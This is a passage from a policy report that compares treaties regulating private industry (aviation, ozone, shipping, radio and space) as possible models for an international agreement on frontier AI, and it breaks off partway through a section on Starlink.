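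The rules of an AI treaty would also have to change faster. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, states added the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1, but the change took effect only in June 2020. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced its best model more than once. Novichoks were already illegal under the general ban on chemical weapons, but the delay affected declarations and inspections. An AI treaty could also combine a broad prohibition with a technical list, as long as experts could update the list quickly.

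The chemical industry's support may be the hardest thing to reproduce in an AI treaty. Manufacturers accepted inspections to prove that they were not making chemical weapons, which they had already stopped selling. Requiring AI developers to test and secure their models would be a comparable burden. A limit on training the most capable models would restrict the developers' main product, so they would have much less reason to help write it. Several of their chief executives did, however, back a joint slowdown in September 2026.

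## Civil aviation rules before and after airlines were privatised

Private airlines now follow safety rules set under a treaty between states, which makes civil aviation a possible precedent for AI. But when 52 governments met in Chicago in late 1944 to write that treaty, most international airlines belonged to a government or depended on one. Many became private companies decades later, and the treaty stayed in force.

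### Flag carriers

A flag carrier is an airline that represents its country on international routes, usually with government support. Britain's was Imperial Airways, which the government helped create in 1924 by merging four small companies. It had private shareholders, but also government-appointed directors and a subsidy of £1 million over ten years. The state-owned BOAC replaced it in 1940. Air France began in 1933 as a merger of private airlines in which the state took a minority stake, and the government nationalised it in 1945.

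The Soviet state owned and ran Aeroflot, but complete control over its airline did not make the government more willing to accept international rules. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970.

Pan American was a private company, but the US Post Office gave it nearly all the early contracts to carry mail abroad, and this income supported routes that passenger fares could not have covered. Cozmuta (2024), in *Airline privatisation in Europe and industry dynamics*, calls Pan American the de facto international flag carrier of the United States.

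Cozmuta also writes that governments wholly or mostly owned the majority of European airlines founded before the Second World War. This may be too strong, since Imperial Airways and Air France both started with mainly private capital. But state ownership was spreading when the treaty was written, and it lasted for decades. Britain sold British Airways in 1987, Germany sold the last of its Lufthansa shares in 1997, and France sold part of Air France in 1999.

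Some counts exist for later years, but they measure different things. The International Chamber of Commerce's *State aid to airlines* is dated 2016, but it includes a survey that appears to date from the mid-1990s. OECD's *The COVID-19 crisis and state ownership in the economy* covers mostly rich countries and leaves out the United States. ICAO's *Compilation of Information on Air Carriers' Ownership* (2025) counts airlines by region.

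| Date | Airlines or countries counted | State ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Europe's ten largest international airlines | Nine wholly public, one half public |
| Mid-1990s | 150 airlines worldwide | 70 majority state-owned, 20 minority, 60 with no state shares |
| 2018 | 35 OECD countries | State controlled an international passenger airline in 10 |
| 2025 | African airlines | 34% at least half state-owned, 56% fully private |
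| 2025 | Asia-Pacific airlines | 22% at least half state-owned, 66% fully private |

The 1981 figures for state ownership, from Cozmuta, are too high, because Swissair was mostly private and both KLM and Lufthansa had private shareholders. The 2025 figures probably make the industry look more private than it is. They give a small charter firm the same weight as Air China, which is majority state-owned. They also list the budget airline Scoot as having no state shares, although its owner, Singapore Airlines, is 56 per cent government-owned.

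Governments can also reverse privatisation. During the pandemic Germany took a 20 per cent stake in Lufthansa as part of a €9 billion rescue, according to DW's *Coronavirus*, and later sold it. France again became the largest shareholder in Air France-KLM, with up to 30 per cent, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Europe airlines forced to wed*. Neither country had to renegotiate the treaty or change its position in ICAO.

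### How the rules reach an airline

Suppose ICAO wants cockpit voice recorders to keep longer recordings. Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, it can adopt international standards. Its council of elected member states passes the new standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object.

Each state then has to write the standard into its own rules. Under Article 38, a state that finds this impracticable can keep a different rule, but it must notify ICAO.

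National regulators certify that an airline is fit to operate and that each aircraft is airworthy, and they license the crew. Under Article 33, other states must recognise the aircraft certificates and crew licences if the requirements for them meet ICAO's minimum standards, so an airline can fly to dozens of countries without each one inspecting its planes from scratch.

These rules apply regardless of who owns the airline. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) excludes "state aircraft", which it defines as aircraft in military, customs or police service. A passenger jet belonging to Ethiopian Airlines, which the Ethiopian government owns outright, is therefore a civil aircraft.

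Ownership does matter for the right to fly a route, which states mostly exchange in agreements between pairs of countries. The United States wanted the Chicago conference to open up routes and fares, but Britain and others feared competition from stronger American airlines, and the negotiators left most of that dispute out of the convention. According to ICAO, route agreements typically require that a country's nationals own and control the airlines it nominates. This makes it hard for an airline to move its headquarters to a country with weaker rules and keep its routes. Some newer agreements base eligibility only on where the airline has its main place of business or which regulator effectively controls it.

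### Audits and the threat of lost routes

Recognising another country's certificates is risky if its regulator is weak. ICAO has audited national regulators since 1999. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate laws and trained staff, and whether it actually licenses airlines, supervises them and fixes problems. The results are public. The auditors can declare a "significant safety concern" when a state appears unable to oversee its airlines, aircraft or airports properly.

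*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes copying parts of this system for AI, notes that audits can also lead to help for the audited country. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its member states can bar foreign airlines from their airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its own assessments of foreign regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. Airlines from a country whose regulator falls short of ICAO standards may not start new services to the United States, though those already flying there can usually continue under closer inspection.

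In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Private airlines such as Aeroméxico and Volaris could not add US routes until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023, although the fault lay with Mexico's regulator. Companies rarely have a commercial reason to want stricter supervision at home, but the sanction gave these airlines one.

This pressure works because Mexican airlines need American passengers. It would work much less well against the United States, because few countries could do without American airlines.

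### What privatisation shows

Britain's duties under the convention stayed the same when British Airways was privatised. The government had promised to regulate aviation, and it could do that without owning an airline. It had also set up a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, in 1972, so aircraft certification did not depend on state ownership of the airline. This is good evidence that a treaty on an industry can work whether the companies are owned by the state or by private shareholders.

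The Chicago Convention is weaker evidence that states could start such a treaty for frontier AI. It took effect in 1947, when many governments owned their main airline and could instruct it to comply. By the time governments sold their airlines, the companies and their investors had known the rules for decades, whereas AI companies have no such experience.

The United States partly fills this gap. Its airlines were private in 1944, and it had the strongest airline industry of any country at the conference. The Senate still approved the convention in July 1946. A leading country with private companies can therefore help found a treaty of this kind.

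However, the convention extended a system of federal regulation that American airlines were already used to. Since 1926 the government had licensed pilots and aircraft, under a law the industry had wanted because crashes frightened customers away. From 1938 it also decided which routes airlines could fly and approved their fares.

The airlines also needed governments to agree. Every state controls its own airspace, so an American airline could not land in London without British permission, and common safety rules made permission easier to get. An AI developer can already sell access to its models in most countries over the internet, so it would gain much less from a treaty than the airlines did, unless states first closed their markets to developers from countries without adequate rules.

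The negotiators could also draw on technical experience. States had agreed an earlier aviation convention in Paris in 1919, and by the end of the Chicago conference they had drafted twelve technical annexes, on subjects such as air traffic control and crew licensing, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*. Methods for testing whether an AI model is dangerous are much less mature.

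### The Boeing 737 MAX

The system relies on national regulators doing their job, and the FAA has long delegated part of its job to manufacturers. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, Boeing employees working under Boeing managers checked much of the design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA did not have enough engineers to check everything itself, and Boeing knew the aircraft best.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. During development Boeing gave the software more power over the aircraft, but important FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. Boeing later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its employees had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need.

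In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air is private and Ethiopian is state-owned, but this made no difference because both had relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft.

Other regulators then stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, while the FAA waited until 13 March. European regulators did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021. In late 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and gave those employees more protection against pressure from their managers, but it did not end delegation.

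ICAO's audits were poorly suited to catching this problem because they examine whether a country has a competent oversight system and do not re-examine each aircraft that the system approves. The United States had one of the most experienced oversight systems in the world.

An AI regulator would face even more pressure to delegate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few private organisations have most of the expertise needed to write technical standards for AI, and they would allow either the developer or a third party to assess a proposed model. Letting developers assess their own models is close to what the FAA did with Boeing. A regulator could reduce the risk by choosing and paying the testers itself, and by keeping enough skilled staff to repeat the most important tests.

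### Certifying countries' AI regulation

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, much as ICAO audits national regulators. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though it does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

The organisation would first set minimum standards for national regulation. In the version the authors sketch, a country would need three kinds of licence:

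- for each model trained with more than about 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer
- for each company that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train models
- for each data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

The organisation would then check whether each country had passed such laws and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to write these restrictions into law. Punishment for breaking the rules would then be automatic unless governments acted to prevent it. Usually governments have to act to punish a country, and each hopes that another will do it.

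A country's own regulator would inspect its developers, so foreign officials would not see the developers' trade secrets. This would avoid some of the difficulties of opening AI companies to inspectors like those of the OPCW. Countries that could not afford a skilled regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies.

The import ban could also put pressure on the United States, which Belfield's chip controls could not easily do. American developers would lose revenue if large foreign markets closed to them. But several countries with large markets would have to threaten a ban at once, and their own businesses would lose access to some of the best models. The United States could also retaliate.

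Enforcement would be harder for AI than for aviation. An airliner from an uncertified country has to land at an airport, where officials can see it. If engineers used an uncertified model to help design a car, customs officers could not tell by looking at the car. The paper concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods. An import ban would also do nothing about a model that thieves copied or a developer published for anyone to download.

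Another difficulty is separating civil from military use. The proposal excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The Chicago Convention makes a similar exception, but an aircraft is normally in either civil or military use at any one time, whereas the US military has used Claude in operations while Anthropic was selling it to ordinary customers. The rules would cover Claude because a company built it for general use, but a government could avoid them by training a similar model itself.

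Trager and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Powerful states agree less about AI than they did about aviation, and some might use the organisation to learn about their rivals' models. Good standards may require knowledge that leading countries refuse to share. If an important market left, others might follow.

As evidence that the approach works, they point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasting must account for part of this improvement, so the figures cannot show how much ICAO contributed.

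Nobody has yet created the proposed organisation. Belfield suggested in 2024 that an international agency could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which test models and share their methods. China, however, was not a member of that network. By then the numbers in the original proposal were out of date. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, 100 times the example figure Trager and colleagues gave a year earlier.

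An international body also needs national rules to certify. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report training runs above that threshold. By contrast, American aviation regulation had rested on acts of Congress for 18 years before the Chicago conference, so no president could have revoked it alone.

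## Treaties on ozone, shipping and telecommunications that regulate private industry

States also use treaties to regulate refrigerant makers, shipowners and satellite operators, many of them private. The ozone treaty pressures refrigerant makers by restricting trade with countries that have not joined. The shipping treaties allow officials to detain foreign ships in port. Radio operators mostly follow the rules because their own signals depend on it.

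### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The parties later turned the cut into a ban, and every UN member state has joined.

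"Consumption" here means a country's net supply, so governments can calculate it without counting the equipment that uses the chemicals. UNEP's *Article 3* defines it as production plus imports minus exports. The formula first multiplies each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage it does to ozone relative to the same weight of CFC-11. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary country.

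| | Tonnes | Ozone-depleting potential | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 produced | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| CFC-113 produced | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| CFC-115 imported | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| CFC-12 exported | 300 | 1.0 | −300 |
| Consumption | | | 1,160 |

If the country's limit is 1,000 weighted tonnes, its consumption is 160 tonnes too high. It can make 160 fewer tonnes of CFC-12 or 200 fewer tonnes of CFC-113, whichever its industry can more easily do without. Since 1993, countries have not been allowed to subtract exports to states outside the treaty, so if 100 of the 300 exported tonnes went to such a state, consumption would be 1,260 weighted tonnes.

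The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the weights that reflect how much each chemical depletes ozone without a new treaty. In 1995 they lowered the weight for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. They can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every party about six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

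Each government divides its national limit among its companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, gave producers and importers tradable allowances. A 1997 amendment also requires parties to license imports and exports. Governments therefore have to monitor some factories and ports, but not the millions of people who own refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors like those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Governments report their figures every year, and a committee of parties questions any country that exceeds its limit. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air, which is how they noticed illegal CFC-11 production in the 2010s.

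Trade limits gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, then stop exporting the chemicals to them, and later stop importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would have lost its suppliers and many of its customers. The parties also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, presumably because customs officers cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would face the same problem.

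Poorer countries needed a further reason to join. They pointed out that rich countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the added cost of switching from CFCs. Poorer countries also wanted access to the new technology, but the parties rejected compulsory licensing, so the chemical companies kept control of their patents.

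### Why DuPont came to support controls

In the mid-1970s, DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of global capacity. It resisted most controls for over a decade, then announced in September 1986 that it supported an international limit on CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that the announcement by itself destroyed the industry's united front. Historians still disagree about whether the company acted because of regulation, science or profit.

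American consumers cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half after scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. European governments refused to follow. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because the US acted alone. In 1986 DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs expected strict new rules at home unless the industry acted first. A treaty would at least bind European competitors such as Britain's ICI.

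DuPont itself credits science, and later told Congress that in 1988 it had committed to phasing out CFCs "voluntarily and unilaterally" after an expert panel reported on ozone loss. The timing supports this, since DuPont announced the phase-out nine days after the panel published its findings. Science explains the 1986 decision less well. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont's own researchers calculated that growing CFC production would do serious damage. But nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the company was still denying any immediate danger.

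The argument for a profit motive is that CFCs had become a poor business. Maxwell and Briscoe show that inflation-adjusted CFC prices had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* argues that the industry had always planned to control the market for substitutes.

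However, DuPont's research spending suggests that it saw no profit in substitutes without regulation. According to Falkner, it spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s but withdrew the funding in the early 1980s, when the threat of new rules had faded and customers had no reason to pay more for substitutes. It revived the programme in 1986 and spent more than $45 million in 1989 alone. Even then the profits were uncertain. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's product, and Congress taxed windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

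Substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) compared the substitutes with chemicals that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. DuPont had identified promising chemicals in the 1970s, but most of the work of turning such chemicals into products came after the treaty.

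The threat of regulation therefore best explains DuPont's 1986 decision, while science probably explains the speed of its 1988 decision. The prospect of profit made both decisions easier to accept. DuPont also had good reason to prefer the treaty's 50 per cent cut to the full phase-out within ten years that the EPA was seeking.

The US government had its own reasons to want a treaty. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because it expected the cuts to prevent so many skin cancers. When the United States first supported international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to adopt the aerosol ban that American companies already obeyed.

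AI developers could come to support a treaty for the same reason DuPont did, but only if they expected strict rules at home. A developer that expects no such rules has little to gain from imposing them on its foreign rivals, unless it is worried about the technology itself.

### How shipping rules reach a foreign-owned ship

Governments negotiate most of the rules on ship safety and pollution at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London. Each merchant ship is registered in one country, its flag state, which must apply those rules to it wherever it sails. The flag state makes the rules part of its own law, has the ship surveyed and issues certificates that the captain carries on board.

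Many flag states leave the surveys to classification societies. These private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register in Britain and DNV in Norway, began by rating ships for insurers and now also certify them for governments. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, so a society can attract business by surveying ships less carefully. An owner whose ship fails one society's survey may also try another society.

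Shipowners can also choose which country's flag their ships fly. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register ships whose owners are based elsewhere, a practice called registration of convenience. Ships registered in these three countries make up more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

Port states provide a second check on ships, without which owners could choose the most lenient flag state and classification society. Port officials may board a foreign ship, examine its certificates and look for defects. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner fixes it, and may ban ships they detain repeatedly. Port states that belong to the main treaties must hold ships from non-parties to the same standards, so an owner gains little by registering in a country that hasn't joined.

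Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections so that ships do not face a full check at every stop. In Europe and Canada, officials carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, detained ships 688 times (4.18 per cent of inspections) and banned 19, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* lists a record 35,546 inspections and 1,255 detentions (3.53 per cent). Officials there inspected about two-thirds of the individual ships that called in the region. The Black Sea detention rate was much higher, at 9.07 per cent, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

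Inspectors target risky ships, so these rates probably make the world's fleet seem worse than it is. They are more useful for comparing flags. The table shows selected Paris MoU figures for 2023 to 2025, with rates calculated from the MoU's totals.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
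| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The three big registries of convenience do worse than Norway, but all are on the Paris MoU's white list of good performers. Port inspections give them a commercial reason to keep up their standards, because ships from white-listed flags can qualify for less frequent checks, while ships from flags with poor records lose time in port. The records of classification societies also vary. Over the same three years, inspectors held DNV responsible for problems in 26 detentions out of 18,350 inspections, and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping in 11 out of 273.

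Port inspectors cannot check ships that never come into port. The Paris MoU warns that a growing number of ships have false flags or forged certificates, and says that some substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without stopping. Even for ordinary ships, the detention rate remains well above its pre-pandemic level.

For AI, the equivalent of a port state would be a country where a developer wants to sell. That country could demand evidence of safety tests whether or not the developer's home government had joined a treaty. Inspection would be harder than for a ship in port, because the AI model may be running on computers on another continent. The country could block the service or fine the developer, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model.

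### The postponed vote on the Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by around 2050, and in April 2025 they voted 63 to 16 to approve draft rules called the Net-Zero Framework. Large ships would have had to use steadily cleaner fuel. Those that missed the targets would have paid for "remedial units", and the money would have gone into a fund to reward clean fuels and help developing countries.

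Much of the industry wanted the framework. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose member associations represent more than 80 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, called for its adoption. Its members preferred one global rule to different charges in different regions, and they needed to know which fuels to build ships for. However, several large tanker and bulk carrier owners objected to the design.

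The US government opposed the framework, calling it a global carbon tax. A week before the October 2025 vote, it threatened countries that supported the framework with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year, which needed only a simple majority rather than the two-thirds required for adoption. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

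The IMO Net-Zero Framework came out of a round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that in late November most of the states that spoke still supported the framework's main design, but the working group could not agree on a text.

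The IMO never held the postponed vote. When its environment committee met on 30 November, officials gave the committee the day they had reserved for the vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that members were looking for a compromise and that forcing a decision could make later work harder, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

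The committee instead agreed on the outline of a weaker package. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the package replaces two levels of emissions targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return on the investment. Governments will negotiate the new text in April 2027. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest.

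Governments blocked the framework even though many of the regulated companies wanted it. Commercial interests still played a part, because several of the governments that opposed it depend on selling oil. The case suggests that support from AI companies would not be enough for a treaty if the US government opposed it. The heads of several leading developers removed one obstacle when they backed a joint slowdown in September 2026, but they could not vote in an international negotiation.

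### Radio frequencies and satellite orbits

If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, their signals can interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that began in 1865 as a telegraph organization, exists partly to prevent this. Its member states revise a treaty called the Radio Regulations every three or four years. The regulations divide the radio spectrum into bands and assign each band to one or more uses, such as broadcasting, aviation or satellites.

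A company cannot claim a frequency from the ITU itself. Companies can take part in its technical work as members without a vote, but the Radio Regulations forbid any private person or business to operate a transmitter without a licence from a government. Satellites also need international recognition, which only a government can request. For a typical commercial satellite, the process has five steps:

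1. The company asks its national regulator, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States, to file its plans.
2. The government sends the ITU the proposed frequencies and orbit.
3. The ITU checks the filing against the Radio Regulations and publishes it, and other governments have four months to object that it could interfere with their own systems.
4. The governments and operators concerned work out a solution, for example by changing the power or direction of a beam.
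5. The ITU records the frequencies in its master register, which gives them priority over later filings.

The company normally has seven years from the filing to start using the frequencies, or the claim lapses. Operators of large constellations must then launch the rest of their satellites in stages. States added these deadlines because governments were reserving orbits for satellites that nobody was ready to build. Tonga claimed 16 positions in the late 1980s, planning to lease them to foreign companies, and settled for fewer after other states objected. A satellite company can look for a government willing to help it, much as a shipowner can choose where to register a ship. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites, and an American entrepreneur's start-up planned to use the filing.

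The ITU can remove an unused claim from its register, but it cannot fine a company or switch off a transmitter. Cheating is still hard to hide, because an operator that suffers interference has a strong incentive to find the source. The operator complains to its government, which contacts the government responsible for the other station. Most operators want to settle the matter quickly because they need the same protection for their own signals.

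The system works poorly when someone wants to interfere. In 2024 an ITU board called on Russia to stop interference with European satellites, but it could not force Russia to comply. Shared technical interests also help little when the dispute is over whether a service should be available at all, as in Iran's complaint about Starlink.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

These regimes suggest four conditions that help a treaty to control private industry. None of the regimes meets all of them equally well.

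| Condition | Ozone | Shipping | Radio | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies to regulate | Yes, among CFC producers | No | No, though large satellite operators are few | Yes |
| A substitute for the harmful product or practice | Yes, mostly developed after the treaty | For safety, yes; clean fuel is still expensive | Yes, another frequency, power level or orbit | Only for some risks |
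| Loss of market access as a penalty | Yes, through trade limits | Yes, through ports | Yes, through national licences | Possible, but no treaty provides for it |
| Companies gain from common rules | Yes, the largest producers | Yes, most careful owners | Yes, nearly all operators | Partly |

Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, a small industry. Belfield thought that AI rules could focus on five to ten companies, and according to Maxwell and Briscoe, fewer than six major producers dominated the CFC business. A small industry is helpful but not essential for regulation, since Asia-Pacific officials inspected 19,980 different ships in 2025.

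Finding substitutes is a bigger difficulty. A refrigerator owner hardly cares which chemical cools the food, whereas customers pay for a frontier model because it can do things that other models cannot. A developer can fix poor testing or weak security and keep selling the model, but if the danger comes from the model's abilities, a safe substitute would have to be less capable in at least some respects. Dugoua's results offer some hope because they suggest that a modest binding treaty can create demand for technology that does not yet exist. However, her evidence comes from chemicals with well-defined uses, and nobody knows whether research on safer AI would respond as strongly.

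Denying market access could be a powerful penalty, and the shipping rules show how a group of states can apply a standard even to companies from countries that do not join the treaty. But the Net-Zero Framework vote shows how the United States might respond to a ban on American AI, and few of the governments that yielded on ship fuel would find it easy to impose such a ban.

Whether developers gain from common rules depends on the rule. Shared testing standards could save them from satisfying dozens of regulators. A joint slowdown could also benefit them if each would prefer to move more carefully but fears that its rivals will not. Sunstein calls this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better under a binding agreement but each has a reason to break it. He argues that the Montreal Protocol was not one for the United States, which gained from cutting CFCs whatever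 others did. Radio operators are also in an easier position, because an operator that ignores the rules usually damages its own service and soon receives complaints from its neighbours. A developer that kept training during a slowdown, by contrast, might gain a lead without its rivals noticing.

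## State responsibility for private space companies, and the case of Starlink

Most treaties on private industry require a state to regulate its companies but don't treat the companies' actions as the state's own conduct. The main exception is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each state party internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out.

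### The bargain behind Article VI

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments. The United States wanted to protect its companies, some of which were already planning telecommunication satellites, according to Inside Science. One of them, AT&T, put its Telstar satellite into orbit in July 1962.

The two sides settled the matter in a UN declaration in 1963, and Article VI of the treaty repeats the solution. Companies may operate in space, but their activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, which is directly responsible for them. The Space Review, an online magazine, calls this an "ingenious compromise". It allowed American companies to operate in space and gave the Soviets a government to complain to about them. The United States gave up little by accepting the rule in 1967, since hardly any private companies operated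 satellites then.

Many space lawyers think Article VI replaces the ordinary rules of attribution and due diligence, so a company's breach is the state's breach however carefully the state supervised it. Others think the state breaks the treaty only if it fails to authorise and supervise properly. No international court has ruled on which reading is correct.

The treaty also doesn't define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state. If a company is incorporated in one country, launches from another and controls its satellites from a third, all three could qualify as the appropriate state.

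On either reading, a state is responsible only for breaches of international law, and the treaty contains few detailed rules that a company could break. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and requires "due regard" for other states' interests, but it sets no minimum distance between satellites.

### Who pays for damage

Article VII covers compensation, and the Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the detailed rules. The "launching state" is liable, which means any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility. Several states can qualify for one launch, and a victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. The table compares these rules with the ordinary ones.

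| Rule | What a foreign government must show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attribution | The company acted for the state, or the state adopted its conduct |
| Due diligence | The state failed to take reasonable measures |
| Article VI, on the broader reading | The company broke international law in a national space activity |
| Liability Convention, damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight | A space object from that launching state caused the damage |
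| Liability Convention, damage in space | The same, and that the launching state or people for whom it is responsible were at fault |

In 1978 a Soviet reconnaissance satellite, Kosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The clean-up cost $6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid $3 million, according to IEEE Canadian Review. The two governments reached this settlement through diplomacy. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not test whether a government would pay for damage caused by a private company.

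Fault is much harder to prove in orbit. In 2009 a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium collided with a dead Russian one, and neither government brought a claim. The Russian satellite could not be steered. Iridium might have been able to avoid the collision, but there were no agreed traffic rules for deciding whether it should have.

A government that may have to pay for a company's accident has a reason to make the company insure itself. Since 1988 US law has required launch companies to carry insurance of up to $500 million against claims by outsiders. Under the same law, the government covers a further amount if Congress approves the money.

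### Swarm's unauthorised launch

The United States carries out Article VI mainly by licensing. A commentary in SpaceNews describes a 1984 law on commercial launches as an early step. The Federal Aviation Administration now licenses launches, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio.

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the FCC for permission to launch four tiny communication satellites called SpaceBees. The FCC refused because it feared tracking systems could not follow such small objects reliably. Swarm then put the satellites on an Indian government rocket (Los Angeles Times, *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition*, 2018), which launched in January 2018, only weeks after the refusal (Fortune, 2018).

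Swarm admitted the launch only after the regulator had discovered it, according to the FCC's order. In December 2018 the company agreed to pay $900,000, follow a five-year compliance plan and report its launches in advance for three years.

The US government detected and punished the breach, but it could not bring the satellites back. If one of them had hit another country's satellite, that country could have claimed compensation from India as well as the United States, because the launch used Indian territory and an Indian rocket. A launching state that wants to avoid this risk has to check whether its foreign customers have their own governments' permission.

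### Two-thirds of the world's active satellites

Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, is a much bigger test of Article VI. Fewer than 2,000 active satellites were in orbit at the start of 2019, according to Space Daily's *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (2026). On 28 November 2026 there were 16,931, and 11,186 of them (66 per cent) belonged to Starlink, according to azmth's *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026). Other counts of the total range from about 15,800 to 17,100, depending on the definition of an active satellite.

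SpaceX, an American company, operates most of the working satellites in orbit, so the US government is responsible for them under Article VI. Three disputes show how much control comes with that responsibility.

### China's complaint about near collisions

In a diplomatic note to the UN dated 3 December 2021, China complained that Starlink satellites had twice come dangerously close to its crewed space station. China asked the Secretary-General to remind parties to the Outer Space Treaty of their obligations under Article VI, according to the South China Morning Post.

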